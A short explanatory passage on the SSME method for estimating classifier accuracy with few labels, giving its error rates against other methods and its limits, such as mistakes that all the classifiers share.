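With 20 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled inputs, SSME's accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average across five two-class tasks, including predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments. The next best method was off by 3.4 points. Using the 20 labels alone gave errors 5.6 times as large as SSME's. This ratio fell to 3.0 with 50 labels and 1.6 with 100. SSME with 100 labels was therefore as accurate as roughly 250 random labels used alone (100 × 1.6²).

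SSME worked less well when the researchers fitted it to one classifier at a time, so a buyer with a single product would gain less. It also needs class probabilities and labeled inputs from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones, which a buyer can get by drawing inputs to label at random from the operational pool. Mistakes that all the classifiers share are harder to deal with. If every classifier confidently classifies a certain kind of stroke as healthy, those scans lie in the wrong cloud, and a random sample of 20 labeled scans will probably include none of them.
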